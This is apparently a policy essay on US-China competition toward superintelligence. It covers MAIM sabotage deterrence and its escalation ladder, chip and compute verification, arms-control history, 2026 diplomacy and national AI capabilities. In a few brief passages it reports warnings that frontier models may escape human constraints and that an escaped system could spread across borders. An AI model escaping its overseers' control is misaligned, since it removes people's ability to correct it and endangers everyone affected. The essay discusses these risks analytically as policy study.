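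Such beliefs could easily be wrong. Patell and Guest report that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. A company's breakthrough could therefore alarm Beijing even if the US government had no access to it. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces. But the companies that talk most about AGI need to impress investors, and the government can do little to quiet them.

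Rendall and colleagues also worry about the opposite mistake, that a country might be too confident. It could enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had disabled some of its weapons, and both sides might then expect to win. Governments might also hand launch decisions to machines. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but a weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might find automation attractive. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system.

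Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain years before AGI are the most dangerous. She compares them with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply unsure about each other. She proposes making progress faster and letting governments follow it through published test results and signs of how much compute each developer is using. She also hopes AGI would help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction.

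Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. Fast, secret progress would give governments less time to correct their mistakes, and she admits that a country which revealed its progress could lose out to one that didn't. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest how hard it is to be open about valuable information. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so speeding up might spare the world many years of uncertainty. If AGI is only a few years away, speeding up would spare the world far fewer years of uncertainty, and there is less time to establish openness.

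### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to be frightened whatever anyone tells them, and propose a system of deterrence based on that fear. Under this system, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each state threatens to sabotage any rival that tries to gain AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author, runs the Center for AI Safety.

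According to one argument, a state racing to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it succeeds. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. The rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it is finished, and a state that expects them to do so should see little point in starting.

The threats form a ladder. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, and other reviewers of the plan describe steps that run roughly as follows:

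1. Spies find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Agents or hackers secretly damage the project, for example by spoiling a training run.
3. The state openly launches cyberattacks on the rival's data centres.
4. It attacks the data centres, or their power supply, with physical weapons.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

At each step the rival has a chance to back down. The two governments would discuss their limits, and neither would protect its AI projects so heavily that the other thought it was preparing to rush to superintelligence. Later, they could rely more on inspections than on spies and sabotage.

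Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat would work. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too big and hot to put underground easily, and most developers have poor security. Protecting everything would take time and money that a country in a close race can't easily spare. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which do not depend on Iran attacking first.

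### Four tests of the threat

MAIM differs greatly from nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM inverts this logic because it requires both sides to be permanently ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and see it as an advantage. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on identifying the saboteur, because a ruined training run is lost whether or not anyone can prove who ruined it. They were responding to *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, which had judged MAIM weaker than nuclear deterrence on both counts.

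A threat to strike first needs a red line, a way to detect when a rival crosses it, the means to destroy the target, and a rival who believes the threat.

A nuclear explosion or an invasion is a fairly obvious red line. For MAIM, Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at the point where thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis objects that developers will approach this point gradually, with no single step big enough to justify an attack. (MIRI is an American institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence.) METR's findings at Anthropic support him, since AI already seems to account for much of the company's acceleration although people still run the research. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines can be vague. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying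 how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, while governments might not agree that AI research had crossed the line.

Detection is harder still. After the Soviet Union's first nuclear test, British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior American officials refused to believe the result. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence. People still disagree about what METR found inside Anthropic, and a foreign spy would usually see less than METR did.

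Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would force states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state must be able to detect violations before it can threaten to punish them, and under this plan it needs the threat to get the inspections that would detect them. The problem is less serious if automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, because spies would have time to notice. If it took days or weeks, even good spies might notice too late.

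A single nuclear warhead can destroy a city, but an AI industry is spread over many sites. Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman argued in 2025 that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Sabotage has limits too. A developer whose training run goes wrong can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis adds that the American and Chinese teams in tabletop exercises often sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects, but he knew of no case in which it stopped either one.

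Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to give states some years to set up a system of inspections, so it doesn't have to work forever. The delay helps only if states use it to negotiate. If each side just sets the other back by six months, the race takes longer but is as close as before. Developers will also get better at stopping hackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that MAIM would then depend on threats of missile attack alone, which they think would be dangerously unstable.

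Whether a rival would believe the threat depends on which step of the ladder is threatened. Governments already spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks, so threats to take the lower steps are believable, but those steps may achieve little. Missile strikes on American or Chinese soil might achieve more, but they could start a nuclear war, so a rival might doubt that anyone would order them. The RAND critics add that a state which reached superintelligence before the missiles were launched might be able to block them. That possibility would encourage both sides to act early on poor information, in what the critics call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

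Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. They are right that frightened governments may try sabotage anyway. But under MAIM, governments would also treat attacks on each other's industry as normal and leave their own industry somewhat exposed, and a government could refuse to do either.

### Would the threat stop anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argue that, even if the threat passed all four tests, a government might as well carry on with its project, since it would certainly lose the project by giving in but would otherwise lose it only if the attack worked. Abecassis similarly argues that the risk of a mere delay is small compared with a chance at dominating the world.

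The objection assumes that the attack would do no other harm and that stopping would bring no benefit. If both countries stopped, neither would have to fear that the other would build superintelligence first, which is supposed to be the main reason for racing. A country that stopped could also keep its other AI systems, which an attack on its data centres might damage.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop. If other states threatened only the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, the rival might choose slower and safer ones. It would also have to divert money from research to protection. If it ignored repeated warnings, the other states would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable reply, but it lowers the aim from preventing a determined bid for superintelligence to slowing it down.

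The critics also disagree with Hendrycks about how governments will see the danger. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that either country would get a decisive lead, since the two were probably only months apart. They also doubted that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that automated research could open a much larger gap quickly, and that intelligence analysts in both countries can see this as well as anyone. In 2026 Mazarr still found no sign that either government was thinking in these terms. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual competition.

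### Taiwan's chip plants

Abecassis would move the red line back to something a foreign government can see, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute. Many of the most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and the United States might defend.

A blockade of Taiwan, or an attack on its chip plants, could hold back American AI without an attack on the United States itself. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. China would lose chips too, but the better American export controls work, the fewer it would lose. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue more generally that a state losing the race might gladly accept a loss of its own to inflict a larger one on its opponent.

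An attack on the plants would come too late to stop a rival on the brink of superintelligence, though, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. An attack would make more sense early in a long race, but that is when a government would find it hardest to justify risking war with the United States and severe economic sanctions. The US deliberately leaves unclear exactly how it would respond.

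War could also lead to attacks on AI. Mueller notes that if China and the United States fought over Taiwan for long-standing reasons, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions. Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion, though Chinese missiles already threaten them. He guesses that AI will help defenders more overall, because attackers have to come out into the open to take territory. He also lists Taiwan among the disputes that countries might care about enough to risk nuclear war. That makes even a limited attack on Taiwan's factories more dangerous than sabotage in a place that no country has even partly committed to defend.

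### Riding out the race

MAIM keeps each country's AI projects vulnerable so that its rival feels safer. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes that the United States make its AI industry hard to cripple and get better at countering new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them. The proposal draws on the Cold War, when a nuclear force that could ride out a first strike did not have to be fired in a hurry. Its aim is to avoid disaster however the race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

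In the earlier inequality, protecting American data centres lowers s, the share of the danger that a Chinese attack could remove. Mueller's earlier chapter notes that protection costs money up front, that an attacker can pick whichever weak point remains, and that private companies may not want to pay for spare capacity. Protection also doesn't reduce Chinese leaders' fear of being dominated, and could increase it by taking away their milder ways of interfering.

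Defences against AI-enabled weapons are more promising, because they lower q for whoever has them. If China could also survive whatever weapons the United States developed with AI, it would have less reason to attack. The United States would then have to accept Chinese defences against American weapons. Patell and Guest point out that it accepted something similar at times during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

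Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, also relies on resilience. It adds better intelligence, enough investment to keep up, and formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so neither side would face a single moment of defeat. Anthropic's recent acceleration makes a sudden jump harder to rule out than when he wrote, although factories and armies still change slowly.

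Promises about how a country would use superintelligence are harder to believe than promises not to attack. Patell and Guest explain that a government might keep its word while others can punish it, and break it once they no longer can. A new president might also want different things, or so much power might corrupt the same president. They conclude that the United States would struggle to reassure China if China were certain of American dominance, but that China would need less reassurance if it had the usual doubts about that dominance.

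For example, suppose an attack would halve the danger but do China a tenth as much harm as being dominated would. A Chinese leader should then attack if q is above 20%. A leader who gives even odds on each of the three doubts has a q of 12.5%, so should not attack. If the leader became certain that a decisive advantage was possible, q would rise to 25%, and an attack would look worthwhile. If an American promise then cut the leader's fear of how the United States would use the advantage from 50% to 25%, q would fall back to 12.5%.

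## Whether rivals could agree on limits

Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit an arms race while still distrusting each other. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, and it lasted until Japan left at the end of 1936. Each country could check on the others without relying on their word, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies could find. If advanced AI also depends on something big, slow to build and hard to hide, its makers might be able to reach a similar agreement.

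### What made nuclear limits checkable

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, and each used satellites to count the other's silos and submarines. Later treaties added inspectors. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a country can't make without reactors or enrichment plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so its inspectors know how large a discrepancy to worry about.

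AI has no equivalent of the warhead for inspectors to count. A trained model is a file, and a government that promised to delete one could keep a copy on a few hard drives. Counting copies would also reveal little, because the owner of a single copy can run one instance or a million at once, depending on how many chips it has.

Data centres are easier to find. The largest need their own power lines and cooling equipment, which are visible in satellite images, but the images don't show what the chips inside are doing.

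Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to weapons-grade nuclear material, because only a few factories can make them, using machines that are even harder to copy. But weapons-grade uranium has almost no civilian use, while a chip that trains a dangerous model can also run a customer service chatbot. Finding 10,000 undeclared chips would therefore be weaker evidence of a violation than finding undeclared weapons-grade uranium, since the chips may belong to an ordinary business.

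### The dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote the last chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and it runs through the whole economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would have to look closely to tell the uses apart, and a close look at something so widespread would give away other secrets. By contrast, an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks. To confirm what a general-purpose AI model is for, an inspector might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

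They expect AI to make other weapons harder to identify too. Armed forces quickly turned commercial drones into weapons in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war. A warship without a crew needs no cabins, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could pass for an ordinary one.

Governments can also make weapons easier to identify, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles in much the same way as rockets for launching satellites. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened silos so they would survive an attack. The space rockets stayed above ground, so anyone could tell the two apart.

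Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to do this deliberately by forming a cartel. Its members would put verifiable digital marks in military AI systems, run the systems on special hardware or separate networks, and make the systems' reasoning easier to audit than a civilian model's. They would supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same standards. Vaynman and Volpe base the idea on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed on rules for selling nuclear technology and barred India from sensitive technology until 2008.

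Companies might join an agreement because governments are valuable customers, or because staying out would cost them more than joining. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

But a cheat could leave the mark off. The cartel's audits would show that declared military systems carried the right labels, but an undeclared military system would look civilian, which is the problem the labels were supposed to solve. Vaynman and Volpe leave the exact rules to later work.

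The chapter also says that a cartel is possible only if cheating brings a small, short-lived advantage and the first state to reach AGI can't use it to eliminate its rivals. These conditions may hold for the race to equip armed forces with AI, but not in the case that frightens people most, in which whoever reaches superintelligence first dominates everyone else. It also assumes that commercial competition will keep breakthroughs fairly public. That assumption looks less safe since Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment.

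### Looking for one big project

Katzke and Futerman start from the same theory and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They agree that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, but they think a project to build superintelligence would stand out from other AI work. It would need the largest data centres, and the economy wouldn't depend on it until it succeeded. A government could keep its training computers away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors saw fewer secrets. Satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could each catch some of what the others missed.

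They also argue that the checks needn't be perfect, because a government in a trust dilemma doesn't have to be certain that its rival is holding back. Suppose it begins 50% sure that the rival will comply, and that inspections would catch 60% of cheats and never raise a false alarm. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that the rival is complying rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 71%.

That would be enough in the earlier example, in which a government needed to be 62% sure. But if it began only 30% sure, the same clean report would raise its confidence to just 52%, and it would need better inspections. If those caught 90% of cheats, a clean report would raise its confidence to 81%. So mediocre inspections can help governments that already partly trust each other, but may not be enough for those that don't.

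The argument is weaker where it assumes that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary business. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train their most capable models in enormous data centres and sell access to them. If one of those models turned out to be the first superintelligence, or helped to build it, there might never have been a separate project for a satellite to find. A treaty would have to limit the largest commercial training runs as well, so the companies and their governments would have to give up far more than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

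They expect governments to make that sacrifice if they understand the danger, and think political will is a bigger obstacle than technology. They also doubt that a treaty would need the kind of enforcement proposed by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. They think fear of the conflict that a renewed race would bring could be enough. This works only if every government is as frightened as in the model.

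### Counting chips

Proposals to limit compute avoid asking what a model is for. Governments would keep a register of advanced chips, follow them from the factory to the data centre, and limit how much computing anyone could use to train a single model. The amount of computing in a training run is roughly

number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If 100,000 of them run for 100 days at 40% of full speed, they do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations. They also draw more than 100 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take almost three years.

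Developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less compute. Sytsma used an estimate that better software halves the compute needed every six months. At that rate, a training run that would take 10,000 chips 1,000 days now would take them 250 days if it started in a year, and about 60 days if it started in two years. If automated research made software improve four times as fast, a run started in about six months would take about 60 days. Katzke and Futerman concede that such improvements would make control harder. Better ways of splitting a training run between distant sites would also make control harder, since inspectors looking for one huge data centre might miss ten smaller ones.

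Governments could keep lowering the limit, but eventually it would reach computers that universities and ordinary companies use. Researchers need compute for their experiments, so a limit on chips would also slow the discovery of better software, though nobody knows by how much. A compute treaty would probably work for some years but weaken each year, so it would be most useful if governments spent that time on safety research or on a better agreement.

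They would also have to agree on how high to set the limits. If both countries froze their compute at its present level, the United States would keep its lead, and China might resent that as Japan resented the naval ratio. If both had the same limit, the United States would give up more. America's existing checks on chip buyers are meant to keep compute from China, whereas a treaty would need China's help.

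### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy has so far produced nothing close to a limit. The American and Chinese governments separately announced September's incident channel and dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), Beijing said it "respects" Trump's choice of term.

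*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. But the White House didn't say what would count as an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Berkowitz adds that nobody knows what each side would have to tell the other.

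The channel could still be useful in a crisis. If an AI system attacked Chinese power stations without orders, an American official could call to explain before Chinese leaders took the attack for an act of war. They might not believe the explanation, but they could at least question the official. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

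Their accounts of the Shenzhen summit in November have less in common. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions Xi's call for safety coordination and human control but not guardrails.

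The Chinese account doesn't mention an agreement on military AI either. The claim that there was one came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. AsiaOne reported that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower, because it would let a person order an attack and leave a swarm of drones to choose whom to kill. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

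An agreement that humans must decide which targets to attack would be very hard to check, because a foreign inspector can't easily tell whether an officer thought about a target or just approved whatever the computer suggested. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have strong reasons to keep that promise, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake.

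On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to allow outside testing of AI models "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

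None of these agreements has inspectors or penalties, and none limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The American rule on overseas data centres does have legal force, but China had no say in it. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Calls to slow down

Some calls for limits have come from people who build frontier AI. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The request was modest because governments could develop these tools without yet agreeing to use them. But without the tools, a government that became alarmed later would have no good way to slow down together with its rivals.

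Amodei went further in two essays called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first, in September, called for a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported the call. The second, in November, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

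At today's pace, a wait of that length would set a developer back fairly little. On Sytsma's estimate of software progress, a developer that stopped all its research for 90 days would fall behind by a factor of about 1.4. If automated research made progress four times as fast, the same wait would put it behind by a factor of nearly four. These figures overstate the setback, because Amodei would let other research continue. Still, the setback grows as progress speeds up, which is also when safety researchers would most need the time. A country would therefore find it much easier to impose the wait if its rival did the same.

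President Trump doesn't want such a deal. On the day he met Xi in September, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported that he has also said governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accepts talks but said they must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Axios reported that David Sacks, another adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning the leading companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

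Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can usually afford regulation better than small ones. But Amodei's waiting period would constrain the leading company most, and that might well be Anthropic. Trump's objection is weaker if the race is a trust dilemma. An equal limit on both countries would cost American companies some revenue, but it would also slow the Chinese companies he wants them to beat.

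Official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on such risks to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

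Xi's essay does not commit China to a policy. China is behind, so Xi would gain from American restraint whether or not he fears superintelligence. But Aschenbrenner and others have argued for racing on the grounds that China could not be trusted to hold back, and at the moment Xi is asking for coordination while the American president refuses it. The United States could test Xi's sincerity without giving up much by proposing something specific, such as a shared register of the largest data centres, and seeing whether he accepted inspections.

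### Who would run the controls

A body strong enough to stop any country from building superintelligence would itself have a lot of power. Kratsios's objection to global governance raises this issue, which supporters of a treaty often don't address.

In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority to control nuclear energy. Under the Baruch Plan, named after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations, the authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines. It could send inspectors anywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

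The Soviet government wanted the American bombs destroyed first, and the plan was never adopted. In Moscow's view, the plan meant admitting foreign inspectors and forgoing a Soviet bomb while the Americans still had theirs, under an authority in which America's friends would have a majority.

An AI treaty would face the same timing problem. If China stopped its most advanced work first, it would have to trust the United States not to use its lead. If the United States gave up its lead first, it would have to trust China not to overtake it. They could move in small steps, each reducing its compute a little and letting the other check, but this would take time.

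The body's job matters as much as who moves first. The IAEA inspects reactors that others run, and governments decide what to do about violations. The Baruch authority would have run the dangerous plants itself. An AI body modelled on the IAEA might only read chip registers and visit data centres. One modelled on the Baruch authority would resemble the single international superintelligence project that some researchers favour, and its voting rules could decide who ran the world. If every great power had a veto, each could block uses it disliked, but the project might be unable to act. Under majority rule, a coalition could use the superintelligence against everyone else. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel is openly unequal, with stricter rules for outsiders than for members.

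The philosopher William MacAskill proposed in 2026 a global convention to decide how to govern an intelligence explosion. This would give more countries a say before any institution controlled superintelligence. The outcome would depend heavily on when the delegates met. While nobody knows who will win, every government has some reason to want rules that protect the loser. If governments waited until an intelligence explosion was well under way, the leading country could offer the others whatever terms it liked, and they would have little to bargain with except the threat of sabotage.

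## Which countries would gain most

A government that acquired AGI would gain power from it only by using it to make the country richer, better armed or more influential. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the security researcher Jacob Stokes, argues that this step could fail, because AGI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

Suppose design makes up a fifth of the cost of a military drone. If AGI did the design work for free, the drone would be only 20% cheaper. A rival without AGI that could build the same drone at half the original price would still have the cheaper weapon. How much a country gains from AGI therefore depends on its other capabilities, such as low-cost manufacturing.

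### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from a couple of weeks to nine months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

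Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, made America's lead in AI look much smaller in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one test of web programming. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

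But Kimi did much worse at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never used one to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. According to The Decoder, this fits American allegations that Moonshot trained Kimi on the answers of Anthropic's models. A model trained this way might do best on the kinds of task those answers covered.

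Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, put the AI gap between the US and China at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%.

A shrinking gap in test scores doesn't necessarily mean that China is catching up. If an American model scores 70% on a test and a Chinese one scores 60%, the gap is 10 points, and the Chinese model makes a third more mistakes than the American one. If they later score 97% and 94%, the gap is only 3 points, but the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes as the American one.

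Ratings based on people's choices between two answers avoid this ceiling. The Next Web (2026) reported that in March the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on one such scale. If the scale works like chess ratings, people would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. That is a small difference, though people's preferences may be a poor measure of how well a model does research.

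American developers have released stronger models since July. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that China's gap with the US could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A reasonable guess for models that anyone can use is about half a year. The gap may be larger if we count models that American companies have built but not released.

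### Chips, factories and people

The United States has a much clearer lead in compute. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives it about 75% of the world's AI computing performance and China 15%, as of May 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has a newer estimate, from October 2026 and based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

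The two estimates use different methods, so they don't show that China's share has fallen. Customs records may also miss smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. If the 10% estimate left out all of these chips, the true share would be nearer 15%.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that total compute matters more than a small difference between models. Having seven times as much compute as a rival now mostly means serving more customers, but if AI could do a scientist's work, it would be like having seven times as many scientists.

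China is unlikely to close this gap with its own chips soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their combined computing power would be less than 4% of that of Nvidia's. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which keeps a chip supplied with data. It has been using up a stockpile of South Korean memory, and with only Chinese memory, the computing power it produces could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made in 2028, that share would reach only about 11%. Buying Nvidia's H200 chips could help China more, if the US and Chinese governments allow enough sales.

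The shortage hasn't stopped Chinese companies from training good models. Gul (2026) describes LongCat 2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan trained entirely on Chinese chips, in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models, so China could still compete if one or two of them failed.

China is stronger than the United States in electricity and manufacturing. It generates more than twice as much electricity, although that gives AI little help as long as chips are scarcer than power. It does more than a quarter of the world's manufacturing, compared with about a sixth for the United States. In 2024 Chinese factories installed over half of the world's new industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But those factories need foreign chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed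 as the United States to a chip supply shock, so a war that stopped Taiwan's chip plants might hurt China more.

Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Next Web, citing the same index, reports that American private investment in AI is 23 times China's. This ratio overstates the gap in total spending, because the Chinese government funds more of its country's AI. The Council on Foreign Relations put Chinese state spending on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology at about $900 billion over a decade.

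Adoption is the hardest of these to compare, since a chatbot subscription and an automated steelworks both count as using AI. China's AI+ Initiative set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and software agents by 2027, but that target doesn't show how much factories and hospitals already use AI.

### Five ways AGI could shift power

CNAS lists five ways AGI could change the balance between the two countries. It doesn't score the countries on each, but the measurements above give some idea of where they stand.

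AGI could speed up economic growth. If the growth came mainly from software and research, the United States would gain more, because it has most of the compute and the companies that sell AI to the world. If it came mainly from making physical goods more cheaply, China could gain more, even with somewhat worse AI.

A lead in AI could also give one country more influence over what people elsewhere read and believe. The United States starts ahead because American chatbots and search engines are the most widely used outside China. But Gul notes that China's ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has one of the most capable video generators, Seedance. Hollywood studios threatened legal action after a realistic fake of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise, made with Seedance, spread online.

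The United States and China also have different military advantages. American models are better than Chinese ones at breaking into computers, but China could build far more of any drone that an AI designed. Both countries have nuclear weapons, which limit what either could force the other to do.

CNAS includes loss of control in its analysis because AGI could weaken the country that built it. American developers are ahead, so they may be the first to face this danger. A serious accident confined to the United States would help China, but an escaped system might not stay in one country.

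The last mechanism is domestic politics. If AGI put many people out of work, public anger could make a government too weak or distracted to use its new power abroad. American voters could throw their leaders out. China's leaders don't face that risk, but they might not learn how angry people were until it was too late. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare programmes to cushion the effects on society.

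How quickly AGI produces benefits may matter more than who builds it first. If most of the benefits come from work inside data centres within a year or two, China's factories will give it little advantage. If the benefits take a decade to spread through the physical economy, China has time to copy the technology and may be better placed to use it. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the country in second place could still catch up.

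### Chinese models in American companies

China already has some influence through models that aren't the best. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. The chairs cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They called this a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American open models.

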